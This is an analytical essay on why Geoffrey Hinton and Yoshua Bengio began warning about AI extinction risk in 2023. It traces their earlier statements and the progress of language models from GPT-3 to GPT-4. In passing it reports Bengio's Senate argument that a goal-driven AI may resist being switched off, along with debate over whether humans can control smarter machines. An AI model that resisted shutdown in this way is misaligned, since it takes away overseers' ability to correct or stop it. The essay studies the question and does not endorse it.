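# Whether new evidence or old considerations changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds about AI risk in 2023

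## The 2023 warnings and how to judge what caused them

In 2023 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy humanity. Both had worked on AI for decades and had long considered such a disaster remote. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same new AI systems but still believed that people would be able to keep AI safe.

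People cite Hinton's and Bengio's change of mind as a reason to take AI risk seriously, but how good a reason it is depends on what caused the change. If they learned something new about what AI can do, others can examine the same evidence. If they were mostly persuaded by arguments that had been in print for years, their change of mind adds little to those arguments, whether or not the arguments are sound.

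### The three laureates and their field

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, was 75 in 2023 and had worked at Google for about ten years. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, an AI research institute in the same city. LeCun is a professor at New York University and in 2023 was also chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company. The three men received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on neural networks.

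A neural network is a computer program loosely modelled on the brain. A brain cell that gets enough input will "go ping", as Hinton puts it in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, and most of its input is pings from other cells. Similarly, each unit in a neural network adds up the numbers that reach it, giving some connections more influence than others, and passes on a result. Engineers show the network many examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and a training procedure keeps adjusting the connection strengths to make the next answer a little less wrong.

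A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It writes by predicting one word, adding it to the text and predicting again. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Hinton put the number in the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). He was struck that a network so much smaller than the brain could hold far more general knowledge than any one person.

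In this dispute, human-level AI means AI that can do the full range of human mental work, and an existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

### The public events

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company said the model could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and decline inappropriate requests, and let anyone try it for free (OpenAI, 2022). ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months, according to The Star's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023).

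Hinton's first widely noticed remarks came in a television interview with the CBS journalist Brook Silva-Braga. They spoke at the Vector Institute in Toronto on 1 March 2023, according to a notice the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) posted, and the interview aired on 25 March (CBS, 2023). Hinton therefore spoke before OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March, although the interview aired after the release. *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, has a transcript of the key passage. Hinton told Silva-Braga that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but he now thought it might take 20 years or less and would no longer completely rule out five. Asked about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he called it "not inconceivable".

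*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published at the end of March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Hinton did not sign. The Star reported that he thought a pause "utterly unrealistic", and he told CNN that if Americans stopped, people in China would carry on, as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*.

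On 1 May Hinton announced that he was leaving his part-time job at Google to speak more freely about AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He said his age was part of the reason. He had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, he said Google "has acted very responsibly".

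On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio are listed first among the signatories. More than 350 people had signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). LeCun did not sign. Two weeks later, at a press event in Paris, he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023).

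### Timing, control and priority

"He became worried about AI" can describe several changes. A person may change their *timing belief*, which is their view of when human-level AI will arrive, or their *control belief*, which is their view of whether people could control AI more intelligent than themselves. They may also keep both beliefs but change the *priority* they give the risk, meaning how much a danger they already accept in principle affects their work and public statements.

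The three laureates' views show why timing and alarm should be considered separately. In July, Bengio (2023) told a United States Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that he, Hinton and LeCun all now thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. LeCun had been more guarded in June, when the 21st Century Chronicle reported him saying there was "no question" that AI would surpass human intelligence, but that researchers still lacked essential concepts and would need years if not decades to find them. Bengio may have stretched LeCun's view a little. Even so, the three men seem to differ much less about timing than about how alarmed to be.

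The testimony also makes it harder to explain everything by timing. Hinton believed that researchers probably already had the ingredients for human-level AI. Bengio said he agreed with LeCun that current systems lacked something to do with reasoning, though Bengio suspected that a breakthrough was close. He signed the extinction statement despite being closer to LeCun than to Hinton on one of the main technical questions.

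LeCun and Bengio differ more clearly on whether people could control an advanced AI. LeCun argued in Paris that such an AI would still run in a data centre "with an off switch", and that people who found a design unsafe would not build it. Bengio told the senators that an AI pursuing a goal may conclude that it must not let anyone turn it off, since it could not reach the goal once off.

The probabilities attached to the two beliefs also multiply. Suppose a person thinks human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of losing control if it does. The chance of disaster in that period is then 1%. If the first figure rises to 60%, the chance of disaster rises to 6%, even though the person's view about control hasn't changed. A change in expected timing alone can therefore make a danger that once seemed ignorable seem worth a public warning.

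Priority is the hardest of the three to observe, and signatures are a poor measure of it. Hinton refused to sign the pause letter, though he counted himself among those who saw an existential risk. Bengio signed it, but in his April 2023 statement, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote mainly about disinformation and threats to democracy, and said he was "not aligned" with much of what others had written about existential and long-term risks. A reader who saw only the list of signatories would have wrongly concluded that Bengio feared extinction more than Hinton did.

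### What could have changed their minds

The simplest candidate explanation is new evidence, meaning a fact about the world that was not available before, such as how well ChatGPT could converse. If new evidence changed their minds, each man's estimate of the time until advanced AI should have shortened within weeks or months of the evidence appearing. His earlier statements should give a longer estimate, and he should be able to name what surprised him. Other experts who saw the same evidence should also have shortened their estimates, at least somewhat. Bengio's April statement partly fits this pattern. He wrote of an "unexpected acceleration" and thought he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

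A person can also change their mind by working out a new argument from facts they already knew. Engineers had long known that copies of one digital network can pool what each has learned by exchanging their connection strengths, a technique called weight sharing. In 2023 Hinton drew a large conclusion from this about how machines compare with brains. If an argument of this kind was the cause, it could have changed a belief about control as easily as one about timing, since a machine that learns far faster than people is harder to control. The change should date from when the person worked out the argument, not from a product release, and someone who has never used a chatbot should find the argument just as convincing.

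The remaining candidate is reweighting, which means giving more influence to a consideration one already knew, without learning a new fact. If this explains the change, Hinton's and Bengio's beliefs about timing and control should have stayed roughly the same while the priority they gave the risk changed. They should have acknowledged the risk in earlier statements, perhaps in passing, and repeated it later with more urgency but no new estimate. The trigger could be something with no bearing on whether the danger is real, such as retirement, a grandchild, or seeing respected colleagues speak up.

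In 2023, Hinton reported changes in both how much priority he gave to AI risk and how probable he thought it was. The Spectator Australia quotes him as saying he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", which sounds like a change of priority. In his next sentence, he said he now saw a significant chance of it, which is a statement about belief.

A mixture is therefore likely from the start, and the useful question is how much each part contributed. This is hard to judge because the parts affect one another. Someone who comes to think that human-level AI is ten years away instead of fifty has good reason to give the risk more of their time, so a rise in priority is not a sign of reweighting if the change in beliefs accounts for it. Reweighting is more likely if the priority rose by more than the beliefs could justify, or rose when neither belief had changed.

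Bengio signed the extinction statement about eight weeks after his April statement, which had kept its distance from the existential-risk literature. No release on the scale of GPT-4 came in between, so something other than a new model influenced him during that time. He may have been persuaded by reading and argument, or he may have slowly absorbed what he had already seen.

### How evidence should move a belief

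Probability theory has standard terms for how much evidence should count. The *prior* is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing the evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* connects the two. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

A householder wonders whether there are mice in his loft. Based on the age of the house, he thinks the chance is one in ten, which is his prior. One night he hears scratching. He would expect to hear it on 80% of nights if the house had mice, and on 8% if it didn't, because of wind and birds. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 8, or ten. In a hundred such houses, ten would have mice, and eight of those would be noisy that night. About seven of the ninety houses without mice would be noisy too. Eight of the fifteen noisy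 houses would therefore have mice, so his posterior is slightly more than one half.

His neighbour has a branch that rubs against the roof. She hears scratching nearly every night, whether or not she has mice, so her likelihood ratio is close to one and the same sound should barely change her mind. Both of them are being reasonable. LeCun's position in 2023 was somewhat like hers. He thought that chatbots lacked memory, planning and common sense, and on that view fluent text might well appear long before human-level AI did. A surprising result is strong evidence that human-level AI is near only if the result is also more probable when human-level AI is near than when it is far off.

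The loft example also illustrates the other ways of changing one's mind. The householder may remember that he left a sack of birdseed up there in spring and realise that it would attract mice, which is a new argument from a known fact. Or a friend may describe a fire that began when mice chewed through a cable. The householder always knew that mice do this, and he still puts the chance that he has mice at about even, but the next morning he buys traps. This is reweighting, and it may be sensible, since perhaps he should have bought them before.

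### How the judgement can go wrong

Most of what the public knows about Hinton's and Bengio's earlier beliefs comes from what they said about them in 2023, and such recollections are less reliable than statements made at the time. In the CBS interview Hinton gave his former estimate as 20 to 50 years. Two months later he told The New York Times that it had been 30 to 50 years or longer. Bengio told the Senate in July that he used to expect human-level AI in a few decades to a century. In August he gave his old view as "decades to centuries" in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a phrase close to one in the summary of his Senate testimony. There is no reason to suspect either man of dishonesty, since a loose expectation that nobody asked him to write down has no exact value for him to remember. But in both cases the longer estimate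 makes the change of mind look bigger, and so makes the new evidence look stronger.

Press quotations can also mislead. News articles quoted "not inconceivable" from Hinton's CBS interview without its context, which made it read as a considered verdict. In the transcript, Silva-Braga invites Hinton to laugh off the question, and Hinton does laugh, putting the chance of extinction somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent" before adding that it was "not inconceivable". He had just been talking about Vladimir Putin and autonomous weapons, and he went on to say that his worry was the political system. The LessWrong post concludes, fairly, that the interview is weak evidence of how probable Hinton thought extinction was. The BBC ran a headline on 31 May saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and Taylor repeated the word two weeks later. Bengio denies ever having said it,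 to the BBC or to anyone else.

In a Facebook exchange in the spring, preserved in a comment on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, LeCun wrote that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Within weeks both had signed the extinction statement. LeCun may have been right about them when he wrote it, but second-hand reports of belief deserve some skepticism even when they come from close colleagues, including Bengio's report of what LeCun believes about timing.

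Finally, people who said nothing about a danger before 2023 may still have seen it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the May statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement's preamble, which notes that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the gravest risks. Hinton had an employer, Google, to consider until May. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team, complained that he had not spoken out during his years of influence there. She was referring to present harms such as discrimination, but what Hinton did not say about other risks while at Google is also poor evidence of what he thought.

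This excuse is weaker for Bengio, the only one of the three who never took a job with a technology giant. He had also spoken publicly for years about other dangers of AI, such as biased data, automated weapons and lost jobs. His omission of this one therefore probably reflects how he ranked it, though it cannot show whether he thought it improbable or merely far away.

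## What Hinton said about AI danger before 2023

Journalists asked Hinton about the dangers of AI several times between 2015 and 2018, while he worked at Google, and his answers touched on timing, control and priority. Each interviewer asked about something slightly different, such as "common sense", "AI" or a long conversation test, which can make his views seem to have changed when they had not.

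### 2014 and 2015: common sense soon, human-level AI after 2070

In November 2014, Hinton answered questions from the public on Reddit. DeepMind, Google's AI company, had recently built a network that invented its own method of sorting. According to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014), Hinton wrote that this was the first time he had believed deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, would do real reasoning "in the not too distant future". He also said he would be disappointed if in five years no program could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened in it. Both predictions were about when AI would gain a single skill, not when it would reach human level. Still, one impressive demonstration had evidently led him to expect progress sooner eight years before ChatGPT, which makes it more believable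 that another did so in 2023.

Hinton was just as hopeful six months later, when he predicted in The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) that computers would have common sense within a decade. He also saw no reason why people shouldn't grow attached to them. Elon Musk had warned of something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most. Hinton replied that he was "more scared about the things that have already happened", meaning mass surveillance by the NSA, an American intelligence agency. He said that better technology would help the NSA misuse it, and that this worried him more than autonomous killer robots.

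On 22 May 2015, the day after the article came out, Hinton gave the keynote talk at a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London. Afterwards he talked with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might cause their extinction. Khatchadourian (2015) reported the exchange in *The Doomsday Invention*, written for The New Yorker. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton answered that he thought political systems would use it "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian compared this to a remark by the physicist Robert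 Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", he said, but there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

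Hinton's date of 2070 is a belief about timing, and it was late compared with a poll that Bostrom had recently run, in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. The date is also hard to reconcile with what Hinton had told The Guardian, unless he thought that computers would have common sense 45 years before they reached human-level AI. He may have thought so, but it seems more likely that he had never worked out a date carefully and used 2070 to mean "long after my time", since he would be over 120 by then.

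Hinton's remark about parents and children expresses a pessimistic belief about control. His phrase "the camp that is hopeless" may express another. Earlier that day, Bostrom had complained to the meeting about people who made no effort to solve the control problem because they thought it "probably hopeless". Hinton may have been placing himself among them, but he talked about governments when Bostrom pressed him.

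Hinton expected people to put his work to bad use, and his "too sweet" remark explains that he carried on because he loved it. The harm he had just described was political oppression, so the remark should not be read as an admission that he was risking human survival.

### 2016: the backhoe and the radiologists

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Hinton told Maclean's, in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*, that he was surprised DeepMind had managed it so quickly. When the interviewer asked whether it was preposterous to fear that AI would come to dominate humanity, Hinton replied that AI was the intellectual equivalent of a backhoe. He said a backhoe can knock your head off, but nobody would refuse to develop one for that reason. He added that bad things could happen if evil people used a technology, and that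 the remedy was a better political system.

Hinton's backhoe comparison does not fit well with what he had told Khatchadourian ten months earlier, in 2015, that the less intelligent rarely control the more intelligent. A backhoe isn't more intelligent than its driver. Hinton may have been thinking only of the networks of 2016, which really were tools. But the question was about domination, so he could easily have repeated his earlier point. He evidently believed it when Khatchadourian asked him directly, but it had so little influence on him that he didn't mention it when another journalist asked about much the same thing.

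Hinton told Maclean's that he refused to forecast more than five years ahead. But he said AI would not reach human-level ability until networks had as many adjustable connections as the brain, which he put at 1,000 trillion. The largest networks at the time had about a billion, a million times fewer.

Hinton's best-known forecast, also from 2016, went only slightly past his own five-year limit. It was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2025, the journalist Nicholas Thompson told Hinton that he had expected most radiologists to be out of work within five years. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton answered that he had meant only the reading of images, and had expected AI to interpret most of them in about five years, with radiologists checking. Hinton gave this account nine years after the forecast, and it is milder than Thompson's.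 Both versions of the forecast were wrong. Hinton said he was wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is.

In his radiology forecast, Hinton expected too much of neural networks too soon, which counts against explaining his alarm in 2023 as the shock of someone who had always underrated them. He has also underestimated them. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao 2025), he recalled that ten years earlier he would have said that a program able to answer any question at the level of a not very good expert was thirty years away. If he remembers correctly, he was off by a factor of three both times, too early about scans and too late about chatbots. His forecasts, including those he made in 2023, should therefore come with wide margins of error in both directions.

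### The 2018 interview

Hinton set out his views at greatest length in an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt Publishing, 2018). The futurist Martin Ford interviewed 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs for the book, including all three laureates, and let them revise the edited transcripts. Hinton was therefore willing to stand by his published answers, which can't be assumed of a casual remark.

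Ford asked when an AI might pass a two-hour Turing test by holding a wide-ranging conversation as well as a person. Hinton saw "a reasonable amount of probability" of this happening in somewhere between 10 and 100 years, and a very small probability before the end of the next decade. He expected AI to overtake people at many other things first, because networks would need "quite a long time" to reason as well as people do. Ford also asked his interviewees for the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance. Only the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2029) and the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2200) answered on the record, so Hinton's estimate is not public.

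Hinton added that there was a big probability of something else wiping out humanity within those hundred years. He named two existential threats "much bigger than AI": global nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student making a virus that is extremely contagious, extremely lethal and slow to show symptoms. He said people should worry about those and "not ultra-intelligent systems".

This is the plainest statement of priority he made before 2023. In it he accepts that AI is an existential threat but ranks it well below others. His distant timeline justifies part of that ranking, but perhaps not all of it. Suppose Hinton gave a 60% chance that an AI would pass the two-hour test within his range of 2028 to 2118, spread evenly over those 90 years. The chance of a pass by 2048 would then be about 13%. If people had even odds of keeping control, which is generous given what he told Khatchadourian,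 the chance of losing it within thirty years was between 6% and 7%. The true figure would be lower, since an AI that can hold a long conversation need not be more intelligent than people, but it is not obviously far below the chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones support the same conclusion, that Hinton seems not to have combined his belief about timing with his belief about control.

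He was much more definite about misuse. Some of Vladimir Putin's recent statements concerned him, and he wanted the international community to treat weapons that kill without a human decision like chemical weapons. He did not expect countries to stop the research, any more than they had stopped developing nerve agents, but he thought international agreements could keep such weapons from wide use. (He objected to the pause letter in 2023 on similar grounds.) He also worried about the manipulation of voters. He favoured "lots of regulation", though he said he was no expert on it. In 2015 he had ranked killer robots below surveillance, so the order of his concerns had changed, but they were all still about how people would use AI.

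### Two premises without the conclusion

In 2023, Hinton argued that digital networks may be a better form of intelligence than brains because they can share weights. This argument rests on two premises that he had given Ford in 2018.

One premise is that people cannot copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. Hinton explained that a person's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between brain cells, and "there's no way that you can give me your connection strengths". They would be no use to another person anyway, because no two brains have quite the same network. People can only show one another examples of how they respond to things, and learn from those to respond in the same way. He thought Donald Trump's tweets worked like this, teaching followers how to react rather than conveying facts.

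The other premise was Hinton's view that very advanced intelligence would need "communities of intelligent systems", because a community can see much more data than any one member. Engineers would have to distribute the data across many systems, which would communicate so that together they learned from all of it. He therefore thought people were wrong to picture AI as a single system that gets smarter and smarter.

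This is close to Hinton's 2023 argument that digital networks, unlike people, can share their connection strengths because they can be exact copies of each other. But when Ford asked him, in the 2018 interview that Packt Publishing printed, whether intelligence would emerge from connected machines on the internet, Hinton answered, "No, it's the same with people." He said people get most of their knowledge from others, who extracted it from data and then gave them training experiences, and he thought AI would too. He contrasted both brains and artificial neural networks with an older kind of AI, which stored facts as strings of symbols that one system could copy to another. So in 2018 he expected advanced AI to share knowledge much as people do, but in 2023 he presented knowledge sharing as the great difference between them.

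Hinton could have made that change without new evidence, just by noticing that what he had said about brains did not hold for copies of a program.

### 2020 to 2022: the brain still ahead

Hinton spoke about GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, at a conference that October. In MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he said deep learning was "going to be able to do everything", but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" and a massive increase in scale. GPT-3 must understand a lot to write as it did, he thought, though it was not clear how much. It had 175 billion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, so he called it a thousand times smaller than the brain. (The exact ratio is nearer 570.)

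This was fast progress by the measure Hinton had given in 2016. In under five years, the gap between the largest networks and the brain had shrunk from a factor of a million to less than a thousand. Part of the change came from Hinton using a figure for the brain ten times smaller than before, but the networks had also grown 175-fold. At that pace, they would reach 100 trillion connections in about 2026. Scale was only one of his two conditions, and nobody can predict when conceptual breakthroughs will come. Still, by his own reasoning he had grounds in 2020 to bring his expectations forward, and he did not do so in the published interview.

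The interviewer also asked Hinton for his most contrarian view on the future of AI. He said only that his contrarian views kept becoming mainstream. A fear of AI takeover would have fit the question well in 2020, so his failure to mention it suggests that he was not thinking much about the subject, although the published interview was condensed.

Throughout these years Hinton treated the brain as the standard that machines had yet to reach. In KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014), he saw "a small chance" that the brain learns by backpropagation, the usual method of working out how to adjust each connection in an artificial network. In *Four Questions For* (2017), he said that networks still could not generalise well from small amounts of data, and that fixing this might require "radical changes in the types of neuron we use". In 2020 he told MIT Technology Review that networks were surprisingly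 good at learning from little data, "but people are even better". In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, he agreed in the Theory and Practice podcast episode *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (2022) that his main interest was how the brain works, and called good engineering a side effect. He also praised the "amazing things" that models like GPT-3 could do.

In 2023 Hinton said that before he changed his mind, everyone had assumed the brain was best and artificial networks were "kind of wimpy attempts", according to The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. As an account of his own view, this fits well with his earlier statements.

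### The baby and the mother

At the end of 2025 Hinton proposed that engineers build AI with something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even when it was far more intelligent than they were. He told Zhao that the only example he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He said this works because evolution put a huge amount of effort into it. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, and her hormones reward her for being kind to it. Nobody could talk her out of caring, because she would see that this would be bad for the child. Zhao reports that Hinton said he had believed in the maternal-instincts idea for only a few months.

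The observation was at least ten years old, since Hinton had named the same exception to Khatchadourian in 2015 and given the same reason for it. He conceded the case of the baby then, but concluded pessimistically that nobody should count on control by the less intelligent, because it happens only once, through a quirk of biology. In 2025 he treated the quirk as a design to copy. That proposal was new, as Hinton said, but anyone who heard only the 2025 interview would think the reasoning behind it was new too.

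Hinton had done something similar with weight sharing, stating the premises in 2018 and drawing the conclusion in 2023. He seems to make an observation years before he sees what follows from it, and then to experience the conclusion as a discovery. His sense of when an idea was new to him is therefore a poor guide to when he first knew the premises.

In the same interview, he said of his time helping to develop AI, "I wasn't very aware of the risks." That may be true of the 1980s but not of 2015, when he predicted that governments would use AI to terrorise people and doubted that anyone could control it.

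### What was already in place

Hinton was pessimistic about controlling AI by 2015, at least seven years before ChatGPT. The evidence is one interrupted remark, and the backhoe comparison shows how lightly he held the view. But he already had the reason, the exception and the gloomy conclusion, so giving these more weight can explain much of the later change in how he talked about control. It can't explain his later view that digital intelligence may be better than the brain's, because he had never said this before and had often implied the opposite. That view looks like a new argument from facts he already knew.

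Hinton did change his mind about timing, but by less than the date of 2070 suggests. By 2018, two years before GPT-3, the low end of his range was already ten years. On CBS he gave his former estimate as 20 to 50 years, which falls inside that range and is shorter than the 55 years he had implied in 2015, so he did not exaggerate how complacent he had been about timing.

Hinton gave AI takeover low priority mostly because he thought human-level AI was far off. At 67, he expected it no sooner than 2070, so he could reasonably leave the problem of controlling it to others, however hard he thought it was. Once he believed it might come within 20 years, the doubts about control he had voiced in 2015 were enough to make it alarming.

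## What language models had shown, and when

The new evidence that might have changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds came mostly from large language models. Researchers published it gradually between January 2020 and March 2023. Several groups of forecasters and researchers recorded their predictions during that period, so it is possible to measure how surprising the results were.

### 2020: scaling laws and GPT-3

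In January 2020, researchers mostly from OpenAI reported that language models improve with size in a regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion adjustable connections, on up to 23 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). They scored each model by its loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. As long as the model had enough text to learn from, its loss L depended on its number of connections N in this way:

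L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given number always reduces the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the connections cuts the loss by about 5%, whether the model starts with a million or a billion. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many connections. On a graph whose axes go up in powers of ten, the results fall on a straight line, which anyone can extend to larger models. By this formula, the largest model in the experiments had about as much uncertainty over the next token as a choice among ten equally likely options. With GPT-3's 175 billion connections, the number of options would fall to about five.

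In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a network hardly mattered, and they saw no sign of the improvement levelling off. Until then, a researcher could reasonably have thought that bigger networks would soon stop improving, or that progress depended on cleverer designs. The findings were a good reason to expect that money alone would buy better models. But the power law they found is a pattern in measurements, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns against treating it as a universal theorem. The power law also predicts only the loss, so nobody could use it to work out at what size a model would be able to add, translate or reason.

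Four months later OpenAI described GPT-3, which was ten times larger than any comparable model before it. Until then, engineers usually had to retrain a language model on thousands of examples for each new task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did not change GPT-3's connection strengths. They gave it worked examples of a task, usually 10 to 100, followed by a new question, and let it continue the text. With these examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. It had probably not memorised the answers, since the researchers found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit sums when they searched its training text.

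A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion connections got two-digit sums right only half the time and three-digit sums less than a tenth of the time. The loss fell smoothly between that version and the full model, but three-digit addition went from rarely right to fairly reliable. In another test, about 80 people tried to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

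GPT-3 also had obvious weaknesses. It contradicted itself in long passages and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Brown and colleagues thought that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits", and suggested adding human feedback or images. A researcher who read their paper in 2020 could have learned that one network can pick up many tasks from a few examples, and still reasonably believed that the method was nearly exhausted.

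### 2022: jokes and competition mathematics

Google announced PaLM in April 2022. Its largest version had 540 billion connections, three times as many as GPT-3. Google's examples included explanations of why jokes were funny, and Hinton later named these among the things that had impressed him. To explain a new joke, a model has to connect general knowledge with an unstated double meaning. Because Google chose the examples, they are evidence that PaLM could explain a joke, but not of how often it succeeded.

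PaLM's scores on math word problems for schoolchildren are better evidence because Google tested three sizes of the same design. The version with 8 billion connections solved 4% of the problems, the one with 62 billion solved 33%, and the largest solved 57%. A researcher could conclude that GPT-3's jump in arithmetic was not a fluke, and that size also helped with problems that take several steps.

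Competition mathematics still looked out of reach. The standard test was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from contests for school students. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) describes it as covering seven subjects, from prealgebra to number theory, at five levels of difficulty. The largest PaLM model solved 8.8% of the problems, compared with a previous best published score of 6.9%.

On 30 June 2022 a Google team raised the record to 50.3%. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and research papers. Minerva had no calculator. It solved 33.6% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 50.3% when the team took its most common answer from 64 attempts. The team checked only final answers, so some correct ones may have rested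 on bad reasoning.

Of the 43 points between the old record and the new one, about 2 came from PaLM's general training, 25 from the mathematical text and 17 from the voting. None of this required a new kind of network. Lewkowycz and colleagues also ran the test on a language model that OpenAI was already offering to the public. It scored 19.1%, nearly three times the old published record, but nobody had reported this. Minerva was therefore a smaller advance than the published scores suggest, but it was still important evidence against Hinton's 2018 view that networks would need "quite a long time" to reason well.

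### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT added less to what specialists could know about the abilities of language models. OpenAI built it from a model that had finished training in early 2022, according to its launch announcement. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) tested a close relative of that model on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, which most states require of new lawyers. It got 50.3% of the questions right, twice the rate of guessing, and passed in two of the subjects. In December 2022, they predicted that a language model would soon pass the whole multiple-choice part.

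The main change was how easily people could use such a model. Further training had turned a text predictor that needed carefully worded prompts into something anyone could talk to without special skills. This greatly affected how fast AI would spread and how much money would be invested in it, both of which affect how soon more capable systems arrive. It gave less evidence of how close the underlying network was to human ability.

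GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares it with GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind ChatGPT, on exams written for people. On the full bar exam, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at roughly the 90th percentile of test-takers, and GPT-3.5 scored 213, roughly the 10th. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% and GPT-3.5 got 70%.

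GPT-4's famous bar exam result was inflated. Martinez's *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recalculated it against more representative groups of test-takers and put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and the 45th of those who qualified as lawyers. GPT-4 was also uneven. It solved only 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles and did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 in one mathematics contest. When OpenAI showed people answers from both models to the same 5,214 requests, they preferred GPT-4's in 70% of cases and GPT-3.5's in the other 30%.

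Two other findings in the GPT-4 report matter more for timing. OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, so the power law still held at a much larger scale. GPT-4 also did about as well on multiple-choice exams before its training on human feedback as after it, which means its knowledge came from predicting text. In 2020 Brown and colleagues had expected pure prediction to run into limits, but three years later no such limits had shown up in these exams.

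### How far the forecasts were off

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had released MATH, started a forecasting contest with a $5,000 prize pool for each of four tests. Professional forecasters on a platform called Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each test by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that for 2022 they predicted 12.7% on MATH, a gain of about 6 points. Minerva scored 50.3%, a gain of 43 points. For MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely on both tests.

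AI improved somewhat faster than the forecasters expected at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly than they expected at recognising images that someone had altered to fool it.

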